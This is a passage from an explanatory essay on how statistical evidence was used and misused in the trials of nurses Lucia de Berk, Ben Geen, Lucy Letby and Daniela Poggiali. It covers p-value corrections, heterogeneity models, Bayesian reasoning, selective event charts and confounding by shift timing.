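For the nurse with a p-value of 0.5 on each of ten wards, this formula gives 0.84, which is unremarkable, as it should be. For Elffers's three results, a is 19.65 and the expression in brackets is about 214, so 1 in 342 million becomes about 1 in 1.6 million. This figure is approximate because the counts are so small that a p-value can take only a few values. For ward 41, the p-value could only be 0.014 or 1.

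Another way is to pool the wards' data before calculating the probability. De Berk worked 201 of the 1,704 shifts, and 14 of the 27 incidents occurred during them. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong put the probability of at least 14 at about 1 in 3 million. Elffers's correction for 27 nurses would raise this to about 1 in 110,000.

Pooling the wards is also a problem, because incidents were about five times as frequent per shift on ward 42 as at the children's hospital. Gill therefore recommends the Mantel-Haenszel test, which compares the actual and expected numbers of incidents on each ward and then adds up the differences. The number expected by chance on de Berk's shifts was about 1.1 at the children's hospital, 2.4 on ward 42 and almost none on ward 41. That makes about 3.5 in total, while the actual number was 14.

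Multiplying the wards' probabilities exaggerated the result a few hundred times, but the coincidence looked so incriminating mainly because the children's hospital counted eight incidents during de Berk's shifts and none during other shifts. That count alone still gave 1 in 335,000 after Elffers's correction, and a better way of combining wards could not have fixed it.

According to Gill, nobody noticed the multiplication error at the first trial. The court consulted a second expert, a law professor specialising in information technology, who declared the analysis correct. Elffers later admitted to Gill that his wording could have led readers to mistake the 1 in 342 million for a p-value, and regretted combining data that the two hospitals had gathered in such different circumstances.

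### Which nurses to compare her with

Elffers's correction for 27 nurses also depended on whom he counted as possible suspects. Meester and colleagues compare this to a lottery won by John Smith of Leiden, where the probability depends on whether one asks about a winner on his street or anywhere in Leiden. Elffers counted only the nurses on de Berk's ward, but a coincidence on any ward in the country could have led to an investigation. If 100,000 nurses worked where such a cluster could occur, the same correction would turn 1 in 9 million into about 1 in 90.

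The 27 nurses had worked different numbers of shifts, and de Berk had worked many more than most. The standard procedure is to calculate a p-value for each nurse from that nurse's own shifts and incidents and multiply the smallest by 27, but Elffers did not have the figures to do this.

Meester and colleagues prefer to leave out the children's hospital and test the suspicion only on the two Red Cross wards. There de Berk had 6 of the 19 incidents in 61 of the 675 shifts, which gives a p-value of 0.0038. The p-value was this low largely because she worked 58 of her 61 shifts on the ward with more deaths. When they treated the wards separately and added up her incidents, it rose to 0.022, or about 1 in 45. They call this weak evidence of an association, but say it "still leaves one uneasy".

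They also simulated a hospital with eleven equally safe nurses, each working 61 shifts, and compared the nurse with the highest incident rate to the others. De Berk's rate at the Red Cross Hospital was 4.65 times that of her colleagues. In 1,000 simulations, the highest ratio was at least that large 12% of the time when the normal incident rate was set to that of de Berk's colleagues, and 4% of the time when it was set to the average for everyone, including her. The simulation is the fairer comparison when nobody has yet named a suspect, and the p-value of 0.022 is fairer when somebody has. Neither result is close to Elffers's threshold.

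### If nurses differ

All the calculations so far assume that innocent nurses have the same risk of an incident. The doctors whom Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong consulted thought this was true, but the nurses did not. An incident usually begins when a nurse decides to call a doctor, and some nurses call sooner than others. Nurses also said that dying patients tend to die when a nurse they feel comfortable with is on duty, though Gill and his co-authors knew of no research on this. One nurse wrote to a Dutch newspaper that she had been present at 30 deaths during two years of training, while her friend had seen none.

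To allow for such heterogeneity, Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong give each nurse a personal incident rate per shift, λ. Over t shifts, the number of incidents N then follows a Poisson distribution with mean tλ. They assume that λ varies between nurses according to an exponential distribution with mean μ, so that most nurses have a rate below the average and a few have one far above it. The probability that a randomly chosen nurse has exactly k incidents is the Poisson probability averaged over all possible rates:

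P(N = k) = ∫ [e^(−tλ) × (tλ)^k ÷ k!] × [e^(−λ/μ) ÷ μ] dλ = (tμ)^k ÷ (1 + tμ)^(k+1),

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. Adding these probabilities for n incidents, n + 1 incidents and so on gives a simple result:

P(N ≥ n) = (tμ ÷ (1 + tμ))^n.

There were 27 incidents in 1,704 shifts, so they set μ at 27/1,704. De Berk worked 201 shifts, so her expected number of incidents was 3.18. The probability of 14 or more is then (3.18 ÷ 4.18)^14, or about 1 in 46. Correcting the misprinted number of shifts on ward 41 changes this only to 1 in 49.

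The authors attribute the change from 1 in 3 million to "a modest amount of heterogeneity", but the variation they assume is large. If two nurses are chosen at random, there is a two-thirds chance that one has at least twice the other's rate. A nurse at the 90th percentile has 22 times the rate of one at the 10th. In an earlier version of the article, Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, call the exponential distribution a "somewhat arbitrary choice". They mention that the gamma distribution, a more general form, would allow for less variation. The effect is considerable, even with the expected count kept at 3.18:

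| Standard deviation of nurses' rates, as a share of the average | Probability of 14 or more incidents |
|---|---|
| 0% (all nurses alike) | 1 in 150,000 |
| 32% | 1 in 5,200 |
| 50% | 1 in 640 |
| 100% (exponential) | 1 in 46 |

Even if all nurses are alike, the probability is higher than the pooled 1 in 3 million, because the Poisson model also lets the total number of incidents vary. To know which row applies, one would need data on the shifts and incidents of many other nurses, which nobody had collected.

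The result also depends on whether the average includes de Berk's own incidents, which make up 14 of the 27. Without her incidents and shifts, the average falls to 13 incidents in 1,503 shifts, and even the exponential model gives only about 1 in 580. Including her incidents treats them as part of the normal rate, which is the point in dispute, but leaving out a nurse because she had so many makes the average too low.

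The model also could not have detected a murderer, because a nurse who killed patients would have a high incident rate, and the model treats every high rate as ordinary variation. The 1 in 46 shows only that de Berk's count would have been unsurprising if innocent nurses' incident rates varied as much as the model assumed. Gill and Groeneboom (2007), in *One in nine nurses will go to jail*, went further and argued that because heterogeneity explained her count so easily, the count was strong evidence that such heterogeneity exists. This is circular, since murder would have explained the count just as easily.

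The title of that paper refers to their original result. They used Derksen's revised data, with 7 incidents in de Berk's 203 shifts and 23 in all 1,681 shifts. The expected number on her shifts was 2.78, and the probability of 7 or more was (2.78 ÷ 3.78)^7, or about 1 in 9. They later noticed that Derksen had dropped incidents that the court did not consider proven crimes, and they went back to Elffers's data. The 2010 version reports the probability both ways. It was 1 in 7 with 7 of 26 incidents on her shifts, and 1 in 26 with most of the dropped incidents restored, which put 13 of 30 on her shifts.

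Derksen used the same revised counts without allowing for heterogeneity. He applied Fisher's exact test, which uses the hypergeometric distribution, and got 1 in 270 for the children's hospital and 1 in 44 for the three wards together. His removal of incidents had the clearest effect on ward 42, where de Berk's count fell from five to one while all nine incidents on other nurses' shifts stayed in, making her look safer than her colleagues. Derksen also concluded that the chance hypothesis "should be accepted", but a p-value above a chosen threshold means only that the data do not rule out chance.

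### Other reasons for the association

In his first report, Elffers listed five ways de Berk's presence could be associated with incidents even if she had not caused them on purpose. She might often have worked with a colleague who caused them, or worked more nights, when staff are slower to notice an emergency. She might have been slow to recognise emergencies herself, or have volunteered for the most difficult patients. Somebody might have been trying to discredit her. Elffers wrote that the duty rosters could help test the first two explanations, but that the others needed different evidence. According to Gill, the court looked only briefly at a couple of them.

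Critics also raised the timing of shifts as a possible confounder. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong cite a large study of Dutch intensive-care units, which found more deaths among patients admitted outside office hours. Fewer specialists are present on nights and weekends, so a nurse who works many of those shifts may see more emergencies. But the study covered a different kind of ward from de Berk's, and it measured when patients were admitted, not when incidents happened. Neither Elffers nor his critics separated day shifts from night or weekend shifts in their calculations for de Berk's wards.

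The mix of patients may also have changed with the seasons or with the children's hospital's policy on sending dying children home. Managers assign shifts partly by skill, and nurses can sometimes seek or avoid hard ones, so shifts are not random either. Gill writes that in the weeks before Amber's death, a supervisor who already suspected de Berk gave her a difficult shift to see what would happen. Nobody compared the severity of patients' illnesses on her shifts with that on her colleagues' shifts.

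The same is true of nurses' readiness to call a doctor. Gill says that at least one incident on de Berk's shifts was a false alarm raised by a conscientious nurse, but one example cannot show whether she called doctors more often than other nurses did.

The list in the 2010 version of *Elementary Statistics on Trial* shows that the eight incidents at the children's hospital involved only six children. Nurses often work several similar shifts in a row, so a child who is unstable for a few days can have repeated emergencies with the same nurse. If a child's second incident had been certain to occur with the same nurse as the first, there would have been only six independent incidents, and the 1 in 9 million would become about 1 in 159,000. The repeated incidents could not have changed the figure more than this, since at least some of them were weeks apart.

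Each of the other factors can also explain only a limited difference. If incidents are three times as frequent at night, even a nurse who works only nights will have just three times the rate of colleagues who work only days. In Gill's corrected table, De Berk's rate at the children's hospital was still about 11 times that of her colleagues. Night work or difficult patients would hardly explain that without several other factors or more missing incidents. On ward 42, the ratio in Elffers's final table was about 2.7, which one ordinary confounder could have explained.

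### From a p-value to a verdict

Even a correct p-value would have measured only how probable such a cluster was if de Berk's presence made no difference. The judges needed to know how probable it was, given all the evidence, that she had murdered patients. Derksen reports that the police told her family there was a 1 in 7 billion chance that she had not committed the crimes, and that since the world had only 6 billion people, she must be the murderer. This confuses the two probabilities. According to Meester and colleagues, two of whom testified for the defence, the appeal court made the same mistake during their testimony.

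Bayes' rule connects the two probabilities:

odds of guilt after the evidence = odds of guilt before it × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the suspect is guilty, divided by its probability if the suspect is innocent. The econometrician Aart de Vos applied this to the whole case, and Meester and colleagues give his numbers. He began with odds of 1 in 100,000 that a nurse would be a murderer and used four likelihood ratios:

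| Evidence | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| De Berk never confessed | 1/2 |
| Two patients had toxic substances in their blood | 50 |
| 14 incidents happened on her shifts | 7,000 |
| She wrote in her diary of giving in to a "compulsion" | 5 |

Multiplying everything gives odds of 8.75 to 1, or a 90% probability of guilt. De Vos considered a 10% chance of innocence far too high for a conviction.

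Meester and colleagues object that he had to invent almost every number and that he treated the four pieces of evidence as independent. He even needed a probability for the exact number of incidents that a guilty nurse would have. Changing just two of his numbers supports their objection. If the blood tests are worthless as evidence of poisoning, so that their ratio is 1 instead of 50, the probability of guilt falls to 15%. It falls below 2% if the starting odds are also 1 in a million, which is roughly the frequency of serial killers among nurses and doctors that Gill, Fenton and Lagnado take from a 1995 study.

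A narrower approach is to calculate a likelihood ratio only for the shift data. David Lucy, who wrote a published comment on the article by Meester and colleagues, had proposed this with Colin Aitken. In their model, each nurse's incidents follow a Poisson distribution, and the question is how much better the data fit if the suspect has a higher rate than everyone else. If de Berk had r shifts and k incidents, and her rate was μ_L while the normal rate was μ, the ratio is

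LR = e^(μr − μ_L r) × (μ_L ÷ μ)^k.

For the Red Cross Hospital, where 6 incidents occurred in de Berk's 61 shifts, the ratio is about 91 if the normal rate comes from her colleagues alone and 25 if it comes from everybody, including her. The prosecution would prefer the first figure and the defence the second. Each is the largest possible for its normal rate, because Lucy and Aitken set de Berk's rate to exactly the one observed. Even a ratio of 91 would only raise starting odds of 1 in a million to about 1 in 11,000. The ratio compares a higher incident rate with a normal one, not murder with innocence, so a confounder could produce the same ratio.

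Gill, Fenton and Lagnado include such alternatives in a small Bayesian example. They assume a 1 in a million chance that a nurse is a serial killer and a 1 in 100 chance of an unnoticed change in the hospital, such as a new policy or infection. They also assume that a killer will almost certainly produce a cluster, while an unnoticed change will produce one around this nurse 1% of the time. (The article prints 0.1% for the killer, but its results match 99.9%.) When a cluster appears, the probability that the nurse is a killer rises to only 0.9%, and the probability of an unnoticed change rises above 90%.

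The example also includes direct evidence that the nurse murdered a particular patient. It assumes that investigators would find such evidence against 99% of killers and 0.1% of other nurses. If they find it in addition to the cluster, the probability that the nurse is a killer rises to just under 90%. If they look for it and find none, the probability falls almost to zero. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how much de Berk's conviction depended on the alleged poisonings. The cluster could not make up for the evidence from Amber's blood if that evidence was worthless.

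Meester (2019), in *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*, argues that a Bayesian analysis of an entire criminal case is not feasible, because there is often no sound basis for the numbers. The appeal judges in de Berk's case kept asking the defence's experts for better figures than Elffers's. The experts refused because they did not believe any calculation was uniquely correct. Gill thinks this was a tactical mistake, and that they should have shown the court how much larger the probability became when Elffers's method was applied correctly. The judges left statistics out of their verdict without ruling on what was wrong with Elffers's calculation, so defendants in later cases could not cite the judgment to challenge such a calculation.

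## Ben Geen and Lucy Letby: which events entered the chart

At the trials of the English nurses Ben Geen and Lucy Letby, prosecutors presented a group of suspicious collapses and pointed out that the nurse had been on duty for every one. The juries heard no figure like Elffers's 1 in 342 million, so statisticians who doubt the convictions object instead to how hospital staff, police and prosecutors chose the events.

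### The search at Horton General Hospital

Geen worked in the emergency department of Horton General, a small hospital in Banbury, Oxfordshire. In 2006 a jury convicted him of murdering two patients and seriously harming 15 others between December 2003 and February 2004. The prosecution said he had injected patients with drugs because he enjoyed the excitement of reviving them. He received a 30-year sentence and has always denied the crimes.

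The trigger case came on Thursday 5 February 2004, when a diabetic man with stomach pains began struggling to breathe within hours of arriving. He was the second patient that day to collapse unexpectedly. Some colleagues already distrusted Geen and called him "Ben Allitt" behind his back, after the nurse and convicted serial killer Beverley Allitt.

The look-back review took one weekend. Senior staff called in doctors from Oxford and went through case notes with Geen as the only suspect, according to *Ben Geen*, an article in the law and justice magazine The Justice Gap. Gill and colleagues, two of whom had advised Geen's lawyers, write that the team had access to 4,000 patients' records but read only about 30, all from Geen's shifts. The team picked out 18 collapses, and police arrested Geen when he came to work on Monday evening.

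Staff had considered most of these collapses unremarkable at the time, and some were so mild that the patient never went to critical care. Geen was also working double shifts and filling in for absent colleagues, so he would have been present at more collapses than most nurses even if every shift carried the same risk.

Jane Hutton, a statistician whom the defence consulted for Geen's appeal, explains in *Report to the Court of Appeal* (2009) that a review cut the list of 18 cases to 10, the number of alleged cases later rose to 25, and prosecutors finally brought charges over 18. Hutton concluded that the investigators had probably never agreed on one definition of a suspicious collapse. She also pointed out that with only 10 cases, a few other members of staff would probably have been present at all of them. The claim that Geen was the only common factor therefore depended on which cases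 stayed on the list.

### How rare the arrests were

The prosecution argued that respiratory arrests in an emergency department were extremely rare, and unheard of without a cause. In a respiratory arrest, the patient stops breathing while the heart still beats. In a cardio-respiratory arrest, the heart stops and breathing fails as a result. Hospitals also record hypoglycaemic arrests, in which a patient collapses from low blood sugar. Each kind can lead to another, so the label often depends on when someone examined the patient and who filled in the form.

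No witness had figures for how often respiratory arrests happened elsewhere. Geen's lawyers later got some through freedom of information requests, and Gill (2014) analysed them in *Rarity of Respiratory Arrest in ED?*. Twelve hospitals supplied usable data, covering 415 months in all, on patients who went from the emergency department to critical care. The hospitals averaged 0.46 respiratory arrests and 2.2 cardio-respiratory arrests a month. Respiratory arrests outnumbered cardio-respiratory arrests in 94 of those months. The data were poor, and hospitals seem to have understood the questions differently, but the data are enough to refute the claim that respiratory arrests hardly ever happen.

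They do not show that Horton's winter was normal. Gill concludes that a hospital of its size has one or two respiratory arrests a month, but his own average, which includes much larger hospitals, is less than half of that. Horton's archived records show 8 respiratory arrests from December to February. If arrests occur independently at a steady rate of 1.5 a month, the probability of 8 or more in three months is about 1 in 12. At 0.46 a month, it is about 1 in 10,000. Even at that lower rate, the probability that at least one of 200 hospitals would have such a winter within ten years is about 1 in 6. Rates also varied widely between months and hospitals, which makes high counts more likely than this calculation allows.

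Norman Fenton, another of the defence's experts, started from the 18 collapses and calculated that at least one similar hospital in the country could be expected to have 18 respiratory arrests in some two-month period within four years. This is hard to reconcile with Gill's data. Even at 1.5 arrests a month, the simple calculation gives a particular hospital only a 1 in 280 million chance of 18 in two months, so Fenton's conclusion requires a higher rate or far more variation. Gill's figures also leave out patients who never went to critical care, and the 18 included some of these. Nobody had searched another hospital's notes in the same way, so there was no normal number to compare the 18 with.

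Horton's own records also cast doubt on how the arrests were classified. The total for all three kinds of arrest was unremarkable that winter, given how many patients were arriving, but the mix had changed. Respiratory arrests, normally about a fifth as common as cardio-respiratory ones, made up 8 of the 13. Even if Geen had caused extra respiratory arrests, the usual cardio-respiratory ones should still have occurred, and Gill and colleagues question whether December could have passed without a single one. They suspect that staff relabelled arrests after Geen came under suspicion, which would explain the figures, but they do not know when the labels were entered.

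Even the totals depended on who was counting:

| Source | December 2002 | December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Head nurse's chart, shown at the trial | 5 | 7 |
| Inquiry after the conviction | 5 | 6 |
| Hospital records released later | 4 | 4 |

Hutton used the inquiry's figures to examine what would follow if Geen had caused all six arrests in December 2003. The number of natural arrests would have had to fall from five to none. If five was the normal number, the probability of having none that December was below 1%.

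### What the appeal judges and the Review Commission decided

In a September 2009 report, Hutton argued that the data on the collapses were too poor to show whether the pattern was unusual, and so could not show what had caused it. If investigators found the cases by reading the notes of patients admitted while Geen was on duty, they had probably missed similar cases on other shifts. Knowing he had been there could also affect how hard a doctor looked for an innocent explanation. She wanted to know whether anyone had defined a suspicious collapse before the search, and which explanations reviewers had considered for each patient.

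The Court of Appeal refused to hear her in November 2009. Gill and colleagues write that a judge dismissed her written evidence as merely common sense, although they mistakenly say this happened at the trial. According to *Ben Geen*, an earlier article in The Justice Gap, Lady Justice Hallett said in the appeal court's judgment that the jury had been "entitled to, and perfectly capable of, drawing proper inferences" from the pattern.

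The judges had a point, because anyone can understand that a search of one nurse's shifts will find only that nurse's cases. But jurors can apply this only if they know how the search was done, and according to Gill and colleagues, the way the investigation was presented hid this from them. Jurors also could not know from common sense how often patients stop breathing in other small hospitals, and the prosecution's experts had told them that it was very rare.

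Geen then applied to the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which investigates possible miscarriages of justice in England, Wales and Northern Ireland and can send cases back to the appeal court. Several prominent statisticians supported him, including David Spiegelhalter, who told the press that he had no opinion on Geen's guilt but thought the court had mishandled the statistical evidence. *Statisticians question evidence used to convict nurse of murdering patients* reports the CCRC's view that there was "a cogent and compelling body of evidence" apart from the statistics. The CCRC refused to refer the case. *Success in the Case of Ben Geen Brings Justice One Step Closer*, a statement from the barristers' chambers One Pump Court, reports that a High Court judge then ruled that the commission had arguably made a series of failings. The CCRC reconsidered, and by 2022 it had refused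 again.

The commission relied partly on a syringe that Geen had in his pocket when he arrived for work on the Monday. He emptied it into the lining of his jacket, where tests found a muscle relaxant and a sedative. The prosecution said that two patients had drugs in their bodies that no doctor had prescribed. Geen said he had taken the syringe home by accident after a busy shift and that his girlfriend had told him to take it back. The syringe counts against Geen, though Gill and colleagues call it neutral because a cunning killer would not carry a syringe of poison into a hospital. Innocent nurses do take things home in their pockets, but few of them empty a syringe of muscle relaxant when someone stops them. Still, this evidence bears mainly on the patients Geen had treated the previous Thursday. For the other cases, the jury had to rely on disputed medical opinions and the pattern of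 events.

### The chart at Letby's trial

Lucy Letby was a nurse in the neonatal unit of the Countess of Chester Hospital in north-west England. Juries convicted her in 2023 and 2024 of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others in 2015 and 2016. The prosecution showed the first jury a duty chart with a row for each of about two dozen deaths and collapses and a column for each of 38 nurses. A cross meant that the nurse had been on duty, and only Letby's column had a cross in every row.

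The police had asked a retired paediatrician, Dewi Evans, to look for suspicious events in the babies' medical records. Evans has said that when he first read the records, he did not know who had been on duty. If so, this stage was much better than the weekend search at Horton. But the finished chart listed only events that the prosecution attributed to Letby. Her column could not have contained a gap, because prosecutors would not charge a nurse with attacking a baby while she was away from the hospital.

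John O'Quigley, a statistician at University College London, makes this objection in The Justice Gap's *Letby inquiry to take on board concerns*. He says the chart shows only that "when the suspected nurse was on duty – she was on duty". The same article reports that Phil Hammond, a doctor who writes for the magazine Private Eye, found at least 35 deaths or collapses in the period that should have been in the chart. Hammond also wrote that, besides the seven deaths of which Letby was convicted, there were 10 that happened when she was off duty.

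An article on WordDisk instead says that six deaths were missing from the chart and that the jury did not hear about them. Six missing deaths cannot include ten outside Letby's shifts, so the two counts must cover different periods or different groups of babies. Correcting the chart would require knowing how many collapses the same medical review would have classed as suspicious if Letby had been absent, and neither count includes that number.

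No statistician gave evidence for either side. According to Private Eye, the prosecution hired Hutton, who had written the report for Geen's appeal, but dropped her on the advice of the Crown Prosecution Service. The content of that advice is still secret.

### The same ward with every event listed

An invented example shows how much the choice of events matters. Four nurses share a ward, with two on duty at any time. Someone becomes suspicious of nurse A, reads the notes of patients who collapsed on A's shifts, and finds four collapses hard to explain.

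| Suspicious collapse | Nurse A | Nurse B | Nurse C | Nurse D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | × | × | | |
| 3 | × | | × | |
| 6 | × | | | × |
| 9 | × | | × | |
| Present at | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The ward actually had ten collapses that month:

| Collapse | Nurse A | Nurse B | Nurse C | Nurse D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | × | | × |
| 2 | × | × | | |
| 3 | × | | × | |
| 4 | | | × | × |
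| 5 | | × | × | |
| 6 | × | | | × |
| 7 | | × | | × |
| 8 | × | × | | |
| 9 | × | | × | |
| 10 | | | × | × |
| Present at | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

When the chart lists every collapse, A looks the same as everyone else. If C had been the suspect, a search of C's shifts could have produced an equally convincing chart with a full column for C.

The short chart of suspicious collapses would show A present every time whether or not A was guilty. The full list would be different if A was guilty. If A had caused five more collapses, it would have 15, with A present at 10 and each colleague at 6 or 7. That difference would not prove much with so few events.

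The same four rows would be stronger evidence if reviewers had read the notes of all ten collapses without knowing who was on duty. If they then picked out four as suspicious, the probability that all four would fall on A's shifts by chance is C(5, 4) ÷ C(10, 4) = 5/210, or 1 in 42. If they read only A's cases, the probability is 1. So whether Letby's full column is evidence against her depends on whether the chart kept every event that Evans or another expert found suspicious, including any that happened when she was not on duty.

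### The medical evidence against Letby

The prosecution answers that medical evidence proved the crimes and the chart only helped to show who had committed them. Its experts told the jury that somebody had injected babies with air or insulin, forced too much milk or air into their stomachs, or injured them physically. If that is right, the missing deaths matter much less. Detectives who know that several fires were arson can reasonably ask who was near all of them without listing every accidental fire.

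This answer works only if the experts reached their opinions without relying on Letby's presence, whereas some doctors in the de Berk case did rely on de Berk's. They must also have applied the same standard to events on other nurses' shifts. Otherwise there may have been equally suspicious collapses that nobody charged Letby with because she was off shift, and these would have pointed to another culprit or a natural cause.

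Green and colleagues describe an American trial in which the medical evidence was too weak to support such a pattern. Jane Bolding, an intensive-care nurse in Maryland, had been the primary nurse on duty for 57 cardiac arrests, while no other nurse had more than five in comparable periods. Government epidemiologists calculated that her patients were 47.5 times as likely to have a cardiac arrest, and one of them put the probability of this happening by chance at about 1 in 100 trillion. Some of the dead had high levels of potassium, but doctors could not tell whether anyone had poisoned them. The judge excluded a confession obtained by coercion and, in 1988, acquitted Bolding because the evidence showed only that she had been at the scene.

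The Court of Appeal refused Letby permission to appeal in May 2024, and none of her four grounds concerned how the events had been selected for the chart. She challenged Evans's evidence, the medical case for air injection, a direction to the jury and the handling of a complaint about a juror. The judges held that the trial court had been right to let the jury hear Evans. They also agreed that jurors did not have to be sure exactly how Letby had harmed a baby, as long as they were sure she had done so and had meant to kill.

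They refused to admit new evidence from Shoo Lee, a Canadian neonatologist whose research on air in the bloodstream the prosecution's experts had used. In February 2025 a panel of specialists chaired by Lee reported that it found no murders in the medical records, only natural causes and poor care. The medical evidence is therefore as disputed as the chart, and statisticians cannot settle the medical questions.

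### The legal position in late 2026

As of early December 2026, Letby's convictions stand. She is serving 15 whole-life terms, and the CCRC is reviewing the case but has not referred it to the Court of Appeal. On 17 July it used section 19 of the Criminal Appeal Act 1995 to have the Metropolitan Police investigate one aspect of the original inquiry. The police opened a formal investigation on 21 August, and it is still under way. According to Hits Radio's *‘One specific aspect’ of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at*, the investigation apparently concerns an email from a key prosecution witness that differs from his testimony.

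In November, Letby's lawyers also asked for an urgent review of her convictions on a different issue. They cited reported clinical safety concerns involving Peter Hindmarsh, a prosecution expert, and an alleged failure to disclose information (IBTimes UK, *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns*, 2026).

The Thirlwall Inquiry, a separate public investigation into events at the hospital chaired by the judge Kathryn Thirlwall, took the convictions as its starting point and had no power to overturn them. Its report of 15 September 2026 found "failure at all levels" and concluded that some of the killings could have been prevented, according to CBS News' *Some of nurse Lucy Letby's baby killings could have been prevented*.

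The Royal Statistical Society first announced that the inquiry would also consider how courts use statistics, but later withdrew the claim. Its corrected *RSS statement on the statistical aspects of the Lucy Letby case* says only that the inquiry would ask whether people should have raised concerns earlier, including concerns about hospital data. The inquiry's report therefore does not settle the dispute over the chart.

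### Searching without knowing who was on duty

The RSS published its 2022 guidance shortly before Letby's first trial began. In it, the RSS calls on both sides in such cases to consult professional statisticians and use only properly qualified expert witnesses. For the investigation, Green and colleagues want people to judge events by a standard fixed in advance, without knowing facts that could bias them, such as who was on duty. They also want investigators to compare the suspect's time on the ward with other periods and look for everything else that changed.

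Hutton's report for Geen's appeal describes what this would have involved at Horton. Investigators would have started from all emergency patients in a fixed period. They could have defined a case as, for example, a patient whom staff moved to the resuscitation area more than 30 minutes after arrival. They would have counted such cases at Horton and at other hospitals for December to February, and for the same months in the two previous years and the following year. For each case, they would have checked a list of possible causes written beforehand. Reviewers would not have known which staff had been present. The staff list would have included doctors, porters and cleaners as well as nurses, and would have been based on actual attendance, not only on planned rotas.

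Hutton also shows how a comparison can clear a hospital. In 1993, doctors at Alder Hey Children's Hospital in Liverpool noticed that five children with cystic fibrosis had needed surgery for a bowel obstruction within three months. Researchers found 14 such children around the country, six of them Alder Hey patients, and compared each with four similar children who did not have the obstruction. Being treated in Liverpool seemed to double the risk. But once the researchers allowed for the use of a high-strength enzyme medicine, the link with the hospital was no longer statistically significant. If they had studied only Alder Hey's patients, they could not have separated the effect of the hospital from the effect of the medicine.

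That study took about two years, and a hospital that suspects a killer cannot wait that long. Reading all 4,000 of Horton's records at 15 minutes each would have taken 1,000 hours. But the team could have done a smaller blinded review by mixing its 30 files with 60 from similar patients on other shifts, which would have added only days of work. Somebody would have had to remove staff names and signatures, and the reviewers would have had to come from outside the ward, since its own staff might remember who had treated whom.

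Managers can protect patients during the review by taking the suspected nurse off the ward. This is hard on an innocent nurse, but far less so than a wrongful conviction. Staff on the ward will also learn whom the managers suspect, which is another reason to use outside reviewers. If the collapses then stop, that is weaker evidence of guilt than it seems, because an unusually bad run is likely to end anyway.

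A cautious investigation could also lose evidence. Police found Geen's syringe because he came to work on Monday not knowing they would be waiting. If managers had told him on Sunday to stay at home, he could have thrown it away. Blood and urine samples from most of the earlier patients no longer existed by the time anyone became suspicious. Investigators therefore need to secure samples, drug records and rosters immediately, and to search a suspect where they have legal grounds, all of which they can do before deciding which patients are victims.

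Blinded reviewers may also miss a pattern that appears only when someone compares the cases with the suspect's access to drugs. The lead investigator can give them that information in a second round, after they have recorded their first opinions. Anyone who later examines the case can then see which deaths the reviewers found suspicious only after learning who had been there.

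## Daniela Poggiali and Harold Shipman: what complete records can show

In the cases of de Berk, Geen and Letby, critics objected that events were missing from the count. That objection is weak in the cases of Daniela Poggiali, an Italian nurse, and Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, because official registers listed every death, regardless of who was caring for the patient. Prosecution experts attributed about 90 deaths to Poggiali's presence, but the courts eventually cleared her. Shipman was a murderer with more than 200 victims.

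### Poggiali and her colleagues

Poggiali worked from April 2012 to April 2014 at the Umberto I hospital in Lugo, near Ravenna, on a large ward for elderly and seriously ill patients. The death of 78-year-old Rosa Calderoni on 8 April 2014 triggered the case, and the hospital then dismissed Poggiali. According to Gill, in *An Italian CSI drama*, the hospital had already spent three months examining death rates on her shifts. Some potassium chloride, which can stop the heart, had also gone missing and turned up in the wrong place.

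The prosecution's experts, Franco Tagliaro and Rocco Micciolo, had the ward's full record of admissions and deaths, and every nurse's clock-in and clock-out times. They found that patients died more often on days when Poggiali worked, and more often during the hours she was on duty. They then divided the ward into two zones and compared deaths in the zone where a nurse was working with deaths in the other zone during the same hours. This was sensible because a bad month or a dangerous time of day should affect both zones.

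*Statistical Analyses in the case of an Italian nurse accused of murdering patients* (Dotto, Gill and Mortera, 2022) reprints the experts' figures for Poggiali and eight colleagues who worked similar hours. Gill and Mortera had given evidence for the defence.

| | Poggiali | Average of eight colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on duty | 3,577 | 3,616 |
| Deaths in the nurse's own zone | 139 | 61 |
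| Deaths in the other zone | 52 | 55 |
| All deaths while on duty | 191 | 116 |

Poggiali had 139 deaths in her own zone and 52 in the other, a ratio of 2.67, while her colleagues' ratios ranged from 0.66 to 1.56. The difference of 87 deaths is close to the 90 or so extra deaths that the experts said her presence had caused. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap this large, and Gill accepts that it was "striking and real".

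### How time of day can produce an excess

Dotto and colleagues argue that the gap has an innocent explanation, confounding by time of day. On this ward, patients died most often in the morning and least often at night, and full-time nurses tended to work more mornings than nights.

Suppose a ward has 1,000 morning shifts, 1,000 afternoon shifts and 1,000 night shifts. An average of 0.3 patients die per morning shift, 0.2 per afternoon shift and 0.1 per night shift, regardless of who is on duty. One nurse works 500 of the 3,000 shifts, mostly mornings.

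| | Shifts with nurse | Deaths | Deaths per shift | Shifts without nurse | Deaths | Deaths per shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 300 | 90 | 0.30 | 700 | 210 | 0.30 |
| Afternoon | 150 | 30 | 0.20 | 850 | 170 | 0.20 |
| Night | 50 | 5 | 0.10 | 950 | 95 | 0.10 |
| All | 500 | 125 | 0.25 | 2,500 | 475 | 0.19 |

Overall, deaths are 32% more frequent when the nurse is present, which amounts to 30 extra deaths, but the excess disappears within each period. The overall comparison in the bottom row is misleading because mornings make up 60% of the nurse's shifts but only 28% of the others.

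The argument is correct, but it explains little of the excess deaths on Poggiali's shifts. Dotto and colleagues list her starting times, which correspond to about 158 morning, 134 afternoon and 123 night shifts. Night shifts were the longest, covering 42% of the day, and by the official shift lengths she spent about 38% of her working time on them. This difference could add only a few per cent to the deaths she saw.

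Her colleagues' figures support the same conclusion. Poggiali was on duty for 20% of the hours in the two years and 33% of the ward's 572 deaths. If her colleagues' figures cover the same period, they were on duty for an average of 21% of the hours and 20% of the deaths, so full-time work by itself produced no excess. Time of day also affects both zones, but Poggiali's excess was entirely in her own zone.

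### What remained unexplained

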